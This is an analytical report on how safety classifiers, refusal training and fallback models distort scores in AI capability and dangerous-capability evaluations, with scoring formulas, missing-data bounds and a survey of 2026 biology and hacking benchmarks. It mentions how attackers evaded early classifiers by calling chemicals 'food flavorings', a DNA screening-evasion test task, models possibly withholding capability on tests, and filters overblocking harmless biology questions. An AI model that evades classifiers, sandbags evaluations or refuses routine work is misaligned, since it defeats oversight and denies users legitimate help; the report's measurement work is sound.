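# How safety filters affect the measurement of AI capabilities

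## Where safety filters enter a capability test

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, grades the results and reports a score, often the share of tasks solved. Some tasks are exam questions, and others are long jobs that the model works through with tools such as a command line. For the long jobs, the evaluator needs a harness, which is software that runs the model on each task, carries out its commands and collects what it produces.

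A dangerous-capability evaluation applies the same method in a field where the skill could cause severe harm, such as weapons biology or hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report for its June 2026 models, includes one called ExploitBench. The model receives a version of V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, with a known flaw and the patch that fixes it. It then has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to attack the program. Automatic checks record how far the model gets, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses.

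In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, Carter Musheno argues that a skill becomes dangerous once it removes or substantially reduces an obstacle on a plausible route to causing harm. A skill can be impressive without doing this. On this view, an evaluator should ask what a particular actor could do with the model that the actor could not already do with other tools.

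Developers use capability test results to decide how to release a model, and they set thresholds in advance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives two ways a model can meet the company's highest threshold for hacking, "Critical". The model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, met the threshold, so the company's rules required safeguards even for internal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists encryption of the stored model, monitoring of all its tool-using work, and alignment tests that could delay internal use.

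Anthropic relied more on judgment in its June 2026 decisions. The company could not say with confidence whether its new model would significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it treated the model as if it would and applied the corresponding protections. It judged that the model fell below the threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models and added new biology filters. For hacking, it put the model in the lower of two risk tiers but still added blocks. In each case Anthropic added the filters in response to test results, and anyone who later tests the public model has to test it with those filters in place.

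On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with a new set of safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect possible misuse and stop the main model from responding. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners with some of those safeguards lifted. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, when Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model by harvesting its answers, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, responds instead. Anthropic later added work on building frontier AI models to that list.

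The name "Mythos 5" covers versions with different safeguards. The cyberdefense partners got the model with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic also announced an access program for biologists alongside the model. That program removes the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps the cyber ones, so a biologist in it who ran ExploitBench would still have requests blocked.

The pairing is useful for studying measurement because both products have the same underlying abilities. If they score differently on the same tasks under the same conditions, the safeguards are the obvious explanation. The safeguard gap is the score without safeguards minus the score with them.

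### The path of one request

When an evaluator sends an ExploitBench task to a publicly available model, the model itself may decline it. Developers train models to turn down harmful requests, and this refusal training changes the model's weights. A refusal here means any case in which the model declines all or part of a task.

Refusals depend heavily on how a request is worded. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give OpenAI's o3 model two prompts that ask for the same details of an electrical circuit for igniting a fireworks compound from a distance. o3 fully answers the prompt phrased as a dry engineering specification but refuses the one that opens by asking how to light the compound at a distance.

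OpenAI's remedy, which it built into GPT-5, was to train the model on the safety of its answer more than on the apparent intent of the question. Under this "safe completions" method the model picks one of three responses: a direct answer, high-level guidance with the operational detail left out, or a refusal that offers alternatives. In the reinforcement-learning stage, where the model learns from rewards, Yuan and colleagues score each answer for helpfulness, *h*, and for safety, *s*, both between 0 and 1, and set the reward at

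*r* = *h* × *s*.

A detailed answer to a risky question with, say, *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.1 scores 0.09. A vaguer one with *h* = 0.5 and *s* = 1 scores 0.5, so training pushes the model toward the vaguer answer. Given the engineering-style prompt about fireworks, GPT-5 declined to supply currents or resistances, pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered a circuit template with symbols in place of numbers. That may be a sensible reply to a member of the public, but a grader checking for the right current would mark it wrong, and would have to read the text to see that the model had withheld the number. If a partial answer is vague and doesn't say that it omits anything, even careful reading may not show whether the model withheld the detail or didn't know it.

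A safety classifier can block a request that the model is willing to answer. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says the company uses automated monitors of this kind for hacking, alongside refusal training. Anthropic trains its "constitutional classifiers" on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what the model may and may not help with. The first generation judged inputs and outputs separately, and attackers got around this by having the model refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings", so that the output looked innocent by itself. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the newer version judges each output together with the prompt that produced it.

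Judging both sides of every conversation takes a lot of computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper behind the new system, therefore arranges the classifiers in two stages. The first uses little computation and screens all traffic, while the second uses more and checks only what the first flags. In the finished system, the first stage is a probe, a simple classifier whose input is the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes anyway while producing text. Fable 5's hacking safeguards follow this design. A probe screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether the conversation stops.

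Two of Anthropic's choices in tuning these classifiers directly affect testing. It weighted the cyber classifiers' training data toward long, tool-using tasks because those enable large-scale abuse, and modern hacking evaluations are much like these tasks. It also set the classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and reports that Fable 5's was much larger than in any earlier launch.

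The margin can also change after release. On June 12, three days after launch, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend both models. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with an additional classifier, which flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. An evaluator who ran the same coding test on Fable 5 in June and in July would have faced different filters.

OpenAI's safeguards can also act on the account that sends the requests. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says that an organization whose traffic repeatedly looks risky will get errors and may then lose access to the model. For hacking, a suspension can cover the whole organization if it hasn't given each end user a separate identifier, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. A few hundred consecutive hacking tasks from one account probably look much like an attack, and after a suspension the remaining tasks would fail regardless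 of their content. OpenAI has also trained Astra so that it can apply a stricter refusal boundary to users flagged as high-risk, which means the model may answer a question from one user and refuse the same question from another.

### What the evaluator gets back

This report uses "block" for any case in which a refusal or a safety classifier stops the tested model from doing the task. Blocks have no standard form. When a Claude model refuses, the refusal is returned as ordinary text, so Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists it separately from a classifier's intervention. When a classifier blocks the task, the API (the interface through which programs send requests to the model) returns the web's standard code for success, so software that checks only for errors will miss the block. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* shows that the response gives the stop reason as "refusal", usually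 with a category such as "cyber" or "bio", and that its content is empty if the block came before any output. If the evaluator submitted the tasks as a batch, the API labels the blocked ones as succeeded.

OpenAI instead returns an error with the code "cyber_policy", which for some customers can arrive partway through an answer. In other cases, OpenAI delays the response while a further check runs, and no text appears if the check fails. For Google's Gemini models, the result of a block depends on how the customer accesses the model. Under Google's *Safety settings*, a blocked request fails with an error code. On Google's cloud platform, the filter described in *Safety and content filters* clears the content field, so a program that tries to print the answer prints "None". Google's adjustable filters are off by default on recent models, but customers cannot turn off a few protections, such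 as those for child safety.

When a filter blocks a request, a weaker fallback model may answer it instead. In Anthropic's own apps this happens automatically and the user sees a notice. A developer using the main API has to switch it on, and the response then names the model that answered. It is harder to track which model did the work in long tasks. If the classifier intervenes while an answer is streaming, the fallback model can continue from the text already written, so one answer can contain text from both models. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic can also send later turns in the conversation straight to the weaker model without trying the requested one. If one step early in a hacking task is flagged, the weaker model may therefore do much of the remaining work.

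How blocks and fallbacks affect the score depends on the harness. Inspect, the harness from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, labels a classifier block "content_filter" and by default sends the task on for grading. The task then typically scores zero, which UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes as "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". The evaluator can set Inspect to raise an error instead. If a fallback model answered, Inspect records this in the log and in a column of the results, but a percentage in a published table doesn't show whether any tasks were blocked or answered by a fallback model.

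### Taking the safeguards away

In this report, the filtered model is the version the public gets, with refusal training and safety classifiers active. An unfiltered model is a version the evaluator tests with the classifiers off, the refusal training removed, or both.

Switching off a classifier that sits outside the model does not change the model's weights, so the model keeps the same skills and the same inclination to refuse. Google, for example, describes its filters as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behavior. To remove the refusals, a developer usually trains a helpful-only model, a variant that complies with all requests and exists mainly for testing. This training does change the weights, which raises the separate question of whether the variant shows everything the original can do.

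Anthropic used both approaches in June 2026. It ran its hacking tests on Mythos 5 with the classifiers off. It used an earlier helpful-only version for expert probing of the model's weapons knowledge, trials with human participants, and automated tests on known biological weapons. Its automated tests on novel biological weapons did not tend to provoke refusals, so it ran those on the final Mythos 5. Anthropic expected the two versions to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities but did not compare them directly.

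The phrase "without safeguards" is ambiguous. OpenAI ran Astra's main tests of safe behavior without what it calls system-level safeguards, but kept the refusal training because the tests measured the model's own behavior. There are also intermediate settings, such as OpenAI's Daybreak program, which gives approved security professionals access to some models that refuse fewer requests but still refuse some.

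### Five ways to handle a block

Most outside evaluators cannot get an unfiltered model, so they have to decide how to score blocked tasks. They can count each one as a wrong answer (failure scoring), leave it out of the score (exclusion scoring), or let a weaker model respond and count its answer as the tested model's (fallback scoring). The same model can get three different scores on the same tasks.

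Evaluators can also change the task, for example by rewording it until it passes the filter. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* suggests that users whose legitimate requests are blocked narrow them to a defensive purpose and omit unnecessary exploit or laboratory detail. This is reasonable advice for users, but in an evaluation, omitting that detail may remove the skill the test was meant to measure.

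The remaining option is a proxy task, a harmless or less harmful task that stands in for the dangerous one. Anthropic, for example, had teams of biologists use Mythos 5 to plan how to protect rice against a hypothetical engineered fungus. This work requires some of the expertise an attacker would need, but the evaluator still has to show that success at the proxy task is evidence of success at the dangerous one.

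## What each scoring rule does to the estimate

An evaluator testing a filtered model may want to measure how well the underlying model would perform if nothing stopped it, or what the filtered system delivers to its user. If a user asks for an exploit and gets an error message, a score of zero accurately reflects what the system delivered, but it may badly underestimate the model's ability to write the exploit.

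Failure scoring, which counts blocked requests as failures, is correct for the delivered system but biased for the underlying model. If the product passes blocked requests to a weaker model, however, fallback scoring describes what users receive, because it grades the weaker model's answers.

How to score a refusal also depends on the purpose of the test. *MemRiskBench* (Jiang, Yuan and Li, 2026) tests whether AI agents misuse information stored from earlier sessions, for example by disclosing one user's data to another or by forgetting an instruction not to do something. By default it scores a refusal to act as a failure. Refusing is the safe outcome for those two risks, though, so the paper also reports pass rates that count it as a pass. Readers can compare the two sets to check whether the scoring rule affects a finding, such as the result that the smallest of the five models kept users'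 data separate in only 1 of 24 episodes. Neither rule quite fits a capability evaluation, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model can do the task.

### How large the errors are

Suppose the filters block a share *r* of the tasks. Let *a* be the model's accuracy on the tasks it answers, and *u* the accuracy the unfiltered model would have had on the blocked ones. The model's true capability on the whole test is the weighted average of the two:

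(1 − *r*)*a* + *ru*.

The evaluator can observe *r* and *a* but not *u*, so each scoring rule in effect substitutes another number for *u*. Failure scoring uses zero, so its error is −*ru* and it can never overstate capability. Exclusion scoring reports *a* alone, which assumes the model would have done as well on the blocked tasks as on the rest. Its error is *r*(*a* − *u*). Fallback scoring uses *f*, the weaker model's accuracy on the blocked tasks, and its error is *r*(*f* − *u*).

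On a hypothetical test, the filters block 20% of the tasks. The model solves 80% of the tasks it answers and would have solved 60% of the blocked ones, so its true score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 76%. The fallback model solves 45% of the blocked tasks.

| Scoring rule | Score | Error | Score in the example | Error in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | (1 − *r*)*a* | −*ru* | 64% | −12 points |
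| Exclusion | *a* | *r*(*a* − *u*) | 80% | +4 points |
| Fallback | (1 − *r*)*a* + *rf* | *r*(*f* − *u*) | 73% | −3 points |

Exclusion overstates the model's ability here because the blocked tasks were harder for it than the others. If they had been easier, the exclusion score would have been too low. Fallback scoring comes closest with these numbers, but it wouldn't with all others. It is more accurate than exclusion when *u* is closer to *f* than to *a*, which means below 62.5% in this example. Exclusion is more accurate than failure scoring when *u* is more than half of *a*, which means above 40% in this example. An evaluator who doesn't know *u* can't tell which rule is the most accurate on a given test.

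The safeguard gap also depends on the scoring rule, so a published gap is hard to interpret unless the rule is published with it. With these numbers, the gap is 12 points under failure scoring, 3 under fallback scoring and minus 4 under exclusion. The negative gap makes the filtered model appear more capable than the same model without its filters.

Some benchmark designers deliberately use failure scoring. *JMed48k* (2026), a set of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts refusals, unreadable answers and missing outputs as incorrect. This keeps the number of scored questions the same for every model and prevents a model from raising its accuracy by abstaining on difficult ones. This argument works well for a licensing exam, where the candidate decides what to answer, but it is weaker when a separate classifier blocks a model that would otherwise have answered.

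### Why blocked tasks are not a random sample

Exclusion would be harmless if filters blocked tasks at random, since *u* would then equal *a* apart from chance. The statistician Donald Rubin gave the standard account of when an analyst may ignore missing data. The condition, called "missing at random", is that the chance of a value being missing depends only on what the analyst has observed. In the notation that Robitzsch (2021), in *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, uses for test answers, it is

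*P*(*R* | *X*obs, *X*mis) = *P*(*R* | *X*obs),

where *R* records which answers are present, *X*obs holds the answers the analyst has and *X*mis those the analyst lacks. Once the observed answers are known, the missing ones must carry no further information about why they are missing. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that this assumption is widely used and rarely credible outside an ideal randomized experiment.

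Leaving blocked tasks out of the score can bias the estimate, because safety filters select tasks by content, and content is related to difficulty. An evaluator can partly correct for this by grouping tasks by type. For example, if the filters block half of the exploit-writing tasks and none of the code-reading tasks, the evaluator can estimate accuracy within each group and then weight the groups by their size in the full test. The correction fails if the filters block a whole group, because there are no answered tasks to estimate its accuracy from.

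It also fails when the block depends on the answer. Anthropic's newer classifiers judge each output together with its prompt, and they would probably rate a working exploit as more dangerous than a muddled attempt. They would then be more likely to block a task the model was about to solve than an equally hard one it was about to fail. In that case *u* could exceed *a*, and exclusion scoring would understate capability.

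In school testing, by contrast, several psychometricians argue that a blank should never count as wrong, even though students leave many questions blank in PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, often presumably because they don't know the answer. They argue that counting blanks as wrong mixes ability with test-taking habits and makes comparisons between countries unfair. Robitzsch simulated the competing rules and found that counting blanks as wrong gives biased estimates if students skip questions for reasons unrelated to whether they would have got them right, while methods that don't count blanks as wrong are biased if students skip only the questions they would have failed.

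A more general model, named after Robert Mislevy and Pao-Kuei Wu, lets the chance of a blank depend on the answer the student would have given, and it includes both simpler approaches as special cases. For most countries in the PISA 2018 mathematics data, counting blanks as wrong fit better than a leading alternative in which a blank reflects the student's general tendency to skip. This finding about students doesn't carry over to AI models that a classifier cuts off, because their answers are missing for a very different reason.

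Robitzsch's other argument applies better to AI evaluations. He argues that valid results should matter more than how well a scoring rule fits the data, and that comparisons are unfair if countries could exploit the rule. AI developers set their own filters, so under exclusion scoring a developer could raise a model's score by blocking tasks the model does poorly on. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the developer may prefer a low score, and under failure scoring a wider safety margin lowers the score without any change to the model, whether or not the developer intends it.

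Bias audits, which test whether models treat groups of people differently, show how uneven refusals can be. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) collected 720 responses from three small models to prompts about Americans and North Koreans. All 154 confirmed refusals came from one model, Llama 3.1. In one of the two prompt sets, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Auditors often drop refusals before scoring, which would have hidden this difference.

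Putting the refusals back did not help, because the scoring tools that could tell biased answers from unbiased ones mostly rated a polite refusal as unbiased. The group that Llama refused more often therefore appeared to be treated better. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate beside the score for its answers. The equivalent for a capability evaluation is to publish *r* and *a*, ideally for each type of task. A score of 64% alone could come from a model that answered everything and solved 64%, or from the far more capable model in the example.

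### What the answered tasks can establish

An evaluator who won't assume anything about the blocked tasks can still set limits. At worst the model would have failed all of them, and at best it would have solved them all, so its capability lies between

(1 − *r*)*a* and (1 − *r*)*a* + *r*.

In the example, the limits are 64% and 84%. The lower limit is the failure score, which is sound if the evaluator presents it as a minimum. The distance between the limits is always *r*, the share of tasks blocked. Manski, who developed the modern theory of such bounds, stresses that collecting more data of the same kind does not narrow them. A test with 10,000 tasks has less sampling error than a test with 100, but if the filters block a fifth of the tasks in both, the limits are still 20 points apart in both.

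William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954. According to Manski, Cochran later played the suggestion down because the resulting values were too large to be useful. This objection matters little at a block rate of 1%, but it matters a good deal at 20%, since a range from 64% to 84% may well include the threshold that the test was meant to check.

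Extra assumptions narrow the range. In the example, it may be reasonable to assume that the tested model would do at least as well as the weaker fallback on the blocked tasks, which raises the lower limit to the fallback score of 73%. If the blocked tasks are also at least as hard as the rest, the upper limit falls to the exclusion score of 80%. The true figure of 76% lies within that range. But if the classifier tends to catch successful answers, the second assumption is false and the upper limit is too low. Stronger assumptions also make the inference less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

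For multiple-choice tests, a milder assumption is that the model would guess at random on the blocked questions. With four options, it would get a quarter of them right on average, which would raise the lower limit in the example from 64% to 69%. Robitzsch describes a similar scoring rule for school tests, which gives a blank multiple-choice answer the average credit a random guess would earn.

A second run under different filters can also narrow the range. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose records put their patients' chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true chance is the same for all three groups, it must lie between 50% and 60%. An evaluator could combine ranges in the same way after testing one model behind two sets of filters on comparable tasks. This is simpler if the tasks are identical, because any task that gets through in either run has an answer.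 The evaluator must assume that only the filters changed between the runs.

### Retries and long tasks

An evaluator may first respond to a block by sending the request again. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *PentestEval*, a benchmark for penetration testing, the authorized hacking of a system to find its weaknesses. They tested nine models on separate stages of the work and found refusals only in the two stages that produce exploits, where the models refused 6 of 648 initial runs (0.93%). They reran those cases with the same input and did not count the refusals as capability failures.

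At that rate, the choice of scoring rule could change the pooled score by less than a point, but it could matter more for a single model. Claude 3.7 accounted for three of the four refusals in exploit writing. The nine models shared 324 runs in that stage, so Claude 3.7 had 36 runs and a refusal rate of about 8%, roughly nine times the pooled figure. Its success rate at writing working exploits was only 11%.

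Retrying works well when refusals are close to random. If a model declines one attempt in ten regardless of the task, a single retry leaves one task in a hundred blocked. But if a classifier responds to something fixed in the prompt, it will probably block the second request too. On some services, repeated attempts could also put the account at risk.

Retrying until an answer gets through biases the estimate when the classifier's chance of blocking an answer depends on the answer's quality. Suppose a model writes a working exploit in 60 of 100 attempts, and the classifier blocks 90% of working exploits and 10% of failed ones. Six working exploits and 36 failed ones get through, so an evaluator who retries will record success about 14% of the time, although the model succeeds 60% of the time. The final log contains no unanswered tasks, so the score appears complete.

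Long tasks give the filters many chances to intervene. If a classifier stops 1% of steps, independently of one another, a 50-step task has a 39% chance of being blocked at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). So a reported block rate of 1% of requests could mean that filters interrupted about two in five tasks. In the formulas, *r* is the share of tasks blocked, not the share of requests. Filters are also more likely to block a hacking run that is going well than one that is going badly, since an agent that never finds the flaw never requests an exploit.

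If a benchmark awards credit for intermediate steps, as ExploitBench does, the evaluator can keep the credit a model earned before a filter interrupted the run and treat it as a minimum. Scoring only the steps the model reached would overstate its ability, because the later steps in such tasks tend to be harder. PISA makes a similar distinction between skipped and unreached questions. It counts questions a student skipped earlier in the test as wrong, but since 2015 it has not done so for questions the student did not reach by the end.

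When a fallback model takes over partway through a task, the *f* in the simple formula is the success rate of the two models in sequence. The evaluator can't take it from a separate test of the weaker model, because that model may start with a correct diagnosis of the flaw and half of the code, and so succeed at a task it would have failed on its own. The evaluator also can't attribute the result to either model alone.

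### Answers that leave something out

The formulas so far assume that a model's answer fairly reflects its ability. This assumption fails for models trained on safe completions, because a detail they withhold counts as a wrong answer rather than a block.

When a model silently holds back, *a* falls but *r* doesn't rise, so the model's true capability can lie outside even the worst-case limits. Suppose the model in the invented example silently held back on a further 5% of all tasks, which were already counted as wrong in its 80% accuracy. If it could have solved all of them, the upper limit rises from 84% to 89%. Exclusion scoring doesn't help either, because it removes only the blocks the evaluator has noticed.

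The penetration-testing results show how hard it is to rule out deliberate withholding. Yang and colleagues counted a refusal only when a model clearly did not attempt the task, and they take the low refusal rate as a sign that the recorded failures were mostly genuine attempts. They may be right, but their check would not have caught a deliberately weak exploit. Claude 3.7 scored highest of the nine models at finding weaknesses and at judging which ones applied, but tied for last at writing working exploits. Withholding could explain this pattern, but so could a simpler cause, the length limit on the model's answers. The researchers limited them to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), a tighter limit than any they list for the other models, and a long script would not have fit.

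Even open refusals are easy to miscount. Kashif and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but 20 of Llama's refusals used a curly one. Correcting for this raised the ratio of North Korean to American refusals in that set of prompts from 1.15 to 1.76. They also found responses that opened with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answered anyway, and they suggest recording these as a third category beside refusals and ordinary answers. A capability evaluator could use a similar category for answers that give less detail than requested, although someone would have to read the transcripts to identify them.

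### Rankings, indices and trends

Scoring rules are most misleading when people compare models. Suppose an unfiltered model scores 70%. The example model is more capable, at 76%, but failure scoring puts it behind, at 64%. If the unfiltered model instead scores 78%, exclusion scoring wrongly puts the example model ahead, at 80%. The worst-case range of 64% to 84% includes both 70% and 78%, so without further assumptions it doesn't show which model is more capable in either case. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes a similar criticism of worst-case bounds on a treatment effect, which often include zero and so don't show whether the treatment helps or harms.

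*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) studied 25 models as graders of other models' work. One grader declined about a quarter of the requests in a task built on medical texts, while 23 of the others declined none. Scoring each model only on the requests it accepted would have compared the models on different sets of items. *JudgeSense* therefore recomputed the comparisons on the items that every model had answered, and also reported a harsher score that counts every refusal as an error.

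Scoring only the tasks that every model answers compares the models fairly, but it narrows what the evaluation measures. In a hacking evaluation, those tasks are likely to be the milder ones, and a single heavily filtered model can remove the most informative tasks from the comparison for every other model.

An index that averages several benchmarks dilutes the error. If the example test makes up a tenth of an index, failure scoring lowers the model's overall score by 1.2 points, a small amount that may still exceed the gap between two leading models. An index can also exclude a whole benchmark because filters block so much of it, and the model's average is then based on subjects the filters don't affect.

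Some tests, such as PISA, use item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each item and the ability of each test-taker together. An error in scoring one test-taker can therefore affect the estimates for others. If the analyst counts one model's blocked items as wrong answers, those items look harder than they are, and any other model that solves them gets too much credit.

Trends over time are the easiest to misread, because developers change models and filters together. Suppose the successor to the example model solves 85% of the tasks it answers and would solve 70% of the blocked ones, but its stricter filters block 30% of all tasks. Its true capability has risen from 76% to 80.5%, while its failure score has fallen from 64% to 59.5%. A chart of failure scores would therefore show a 4.5-point decline when capability had improved by the same amount. Under fallback scoring, the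 score can also rise without any change to the tested model if the developer upgrades the fallback.

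## Which tasks the filters block

How much each scoring rule distorts the results depends on which tasks the filters block. If filters blocked tasks at random, evaluators could safely leave those tasks out. Filters that block tasks based on danger remove the ones a dangerous-capability evaluation most needs, and filters that block by subject can remove a whole field, including its harmless parts. In 2026 several groups measured blocking directly, mostly in biology.

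### Hidden hazards and alarming words

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin et al., 2026) compares how AI agents handle two kinds of biology task, written by 14 experts. The 61 routine tasks come from published research, though many contain words that sound dangerous. One asks for peptides that bind to a cobra toxin, a request that resembles antivenom research. The other 46 are fictional requests that hide a hazard in the attached data. One asks for help producing an unnamed protein, and only the sequence file shows that it is toxic.

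The researchers ran every task three times on 16 combinations of model and harness, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. To separate the providers' filters from the models' own refusals, they first searched each log for signs of a block by the provider, such as Anthropic's "refusal" stop reason. A second AI model then read the remaining transcripts and marked those in which the tested model had refused. A model can refuse only the requests that the filter lets through, so this method may undercount how often the model would have refused without the filter.

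Across the 16 combinations, 7% to 74% of runs on routine tasks were blocked, compared with 1% to 62% on hazardous tasks. Anthropic's Opus models had the highest rates on both. Nearly every combination blocked routine tasks more often than tasks with hidden hazards, and most of the blocks came from the providers' filters. With GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model refused 4%.

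Combinations that blocked many routine tasks also blocked many hazardous ones (the correlation was 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues infer that the filters react to the surface text of a request. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because it would also appear if some providers set stricter thresholds than others, and the 16 combinations use only four providers' filters. The design also favors the result, because the hazardous tasks avoid obvious warning words while the routine ones contain many. The breakdown by biosafety level, the grade of laboratory containment an organism requires, is stronger evidence. The gap between routine and hazardous block rates widened from level 1 to level 3, as one would expect if the names of dangerous organisms trigger the filters.

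LatchBio, the company behind much of the benchmark, found a similar pattern in a follow-up test, *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*. It ran six openly available classifiers on 73 of the benchmark's tasks. The routine tasks flagged by the most classifiers all name a disease or a hazard. Five of the six classifiers flagged a project to control malaria by altering mosquito genes, and four flagged an Ebola diagnostic test. The large providers use different classifiers, however, and outsiders can't see which of a provider's safeguards caused a block.

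Wintermute and colleagues also told the agent that a task might raise a biosecurity concern and asked it only to decide whether to accept the task. With GPT-5.5 in a harness called PI, OpenAI's filter again blocked 40% of the routine tasks, but the model now rejected another 20%, a third of those that reached it. On hazardous tasks, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6%, up from 13%. The researchers call these figures preliminary because so few runs got past the filters. Because the agent's job changed too, the result doesn't show that mentioning biosecurity alone would increase refusals in a capability test.

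Blocks can track a task's danger more closely than this. LatchBio later tested an updated version of xAI's Grok 4.6, which refused more than half of the hazardous tasks and answered more than half of the routine ones in every harness tried. Nearly all of the refusals came from the model itself, after it had examined the data. Such selective refusal is better for users, but it makes dangerous capabilities harder to evaluate because it removes the hazardous tasks needed to measure them.

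*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) tested whether agents could design DNA fragments, write code for a laboratory robot, and get DNA orders past the screening that suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences. The researchers worded the screening task to conceal its purpose, but three of the leading models refused it every time.

| Model | Fragment design | Screening evasion | Laboratory robot |
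|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 100% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Share of attempts blocked, from Liu and colleagues.*

On screening evasion, the most clearly dangerous task in the set, those three models get no score under exclusion scoring and a zero under failure scoring.

### Harmless questions in a blocked subject

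Safety filters can block many harmless questions. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small private test from June 2026, used the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. It sent each question separately to Claude Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%. The older Claude Opus 4.8, run the same way as a control, answered all 120.

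| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about infrared spectroscopy. All 43 came from four subjects, and the chance of that would be far below one in a billion if the classifier had picked questions at random. The evidence for differences among those four subjects is much weaker. High-school biology had only four more blocked questions than virology, which could be due to chance.

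The author ran the test once, through one client, and nobody appears to have repeated it. The result is also out of date. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology blocked so that people in other fields could use it while the company worked on a more precise classifier. An update on August 7 cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across Anthropic's products. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so repeating the test after the update would probably produce many more answers in school biology than in virology.

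The share of a benchmark that the filters block depends on the benchmark's mix of subjects, so an evaluator could not have predicted it from Anthropic's launch figures. The company said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but most sessions have nothing to do with biology. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when one index counted blocks as failures, Fable 5's score on a graduate science test fell from 93% to 56%, while its overall score changed far less.

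Fable 5 at launch may have been unusual. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that most general-access models seldom refuse legitimate science. Overcautious models wrongly refused mostly prompts that were close to dangerous knowledge, and few about harmless biology. Filters like these would block few questions on an ordinary biology exam but many on a test of advanced virology.

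### One request, three levels of risk

Comparing subjects can't fully separate the effect of danger from that of topic, because a virology question differs from a giraffe question in more than danger. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the request nearly constant and changes its target. It contains 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. In one set, the prompts ask for a protein that binds to a common human protein (labelled benign), a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline), or a staphylococcal toxin under strict US controls (dual-use). The researchers sent each prompt five times to 19 models and used other AI models to classify the responses.

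Block rates rose with the official risk of the target, from 20% on benign prompts to 34% on borderline and 42% on dual-use ones. Individual models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% over the whole set. To measure how well a model's blocks separate risky prompts from safe ones, Weidener and colleagues use Youden's *J*, a statistic from medical testing:

*J* = (share of dual-use prompts blocked) − (share of benign prompts blocked).

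A model that blocks everything has a *J* of 0, as does one that blocks nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest *J*, 0.787, because it blocked 81.7% of dual-use prompts and 3.0% of benign ones. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 blocked the most prompts overall, but its *J* was 0.038 because it blocked benign prompts almost as often as dual-use ones. Claude Opus 4.7 blocked every dual-use prompt and 76.6% of the benign ones, for a *J* of 0.234.

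A high *J* doesn't prove that the blocks were right, because the dual-use prompts kept a legitimate research purpose. A protein that binds to a toxin, for example, could be the start of an antidote. *J* also changes a great deal when the dual-use prompts are replaced with 15 prompts written to be clearly harmful. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 17% of the dual-use prompts and 96% of the clearly harmful ones, so its *J* rises from 0.13 to 0.92. The project's online leaderboard uses the clearly harmful prompts, so its figures are not comparable with the paper's main figures.

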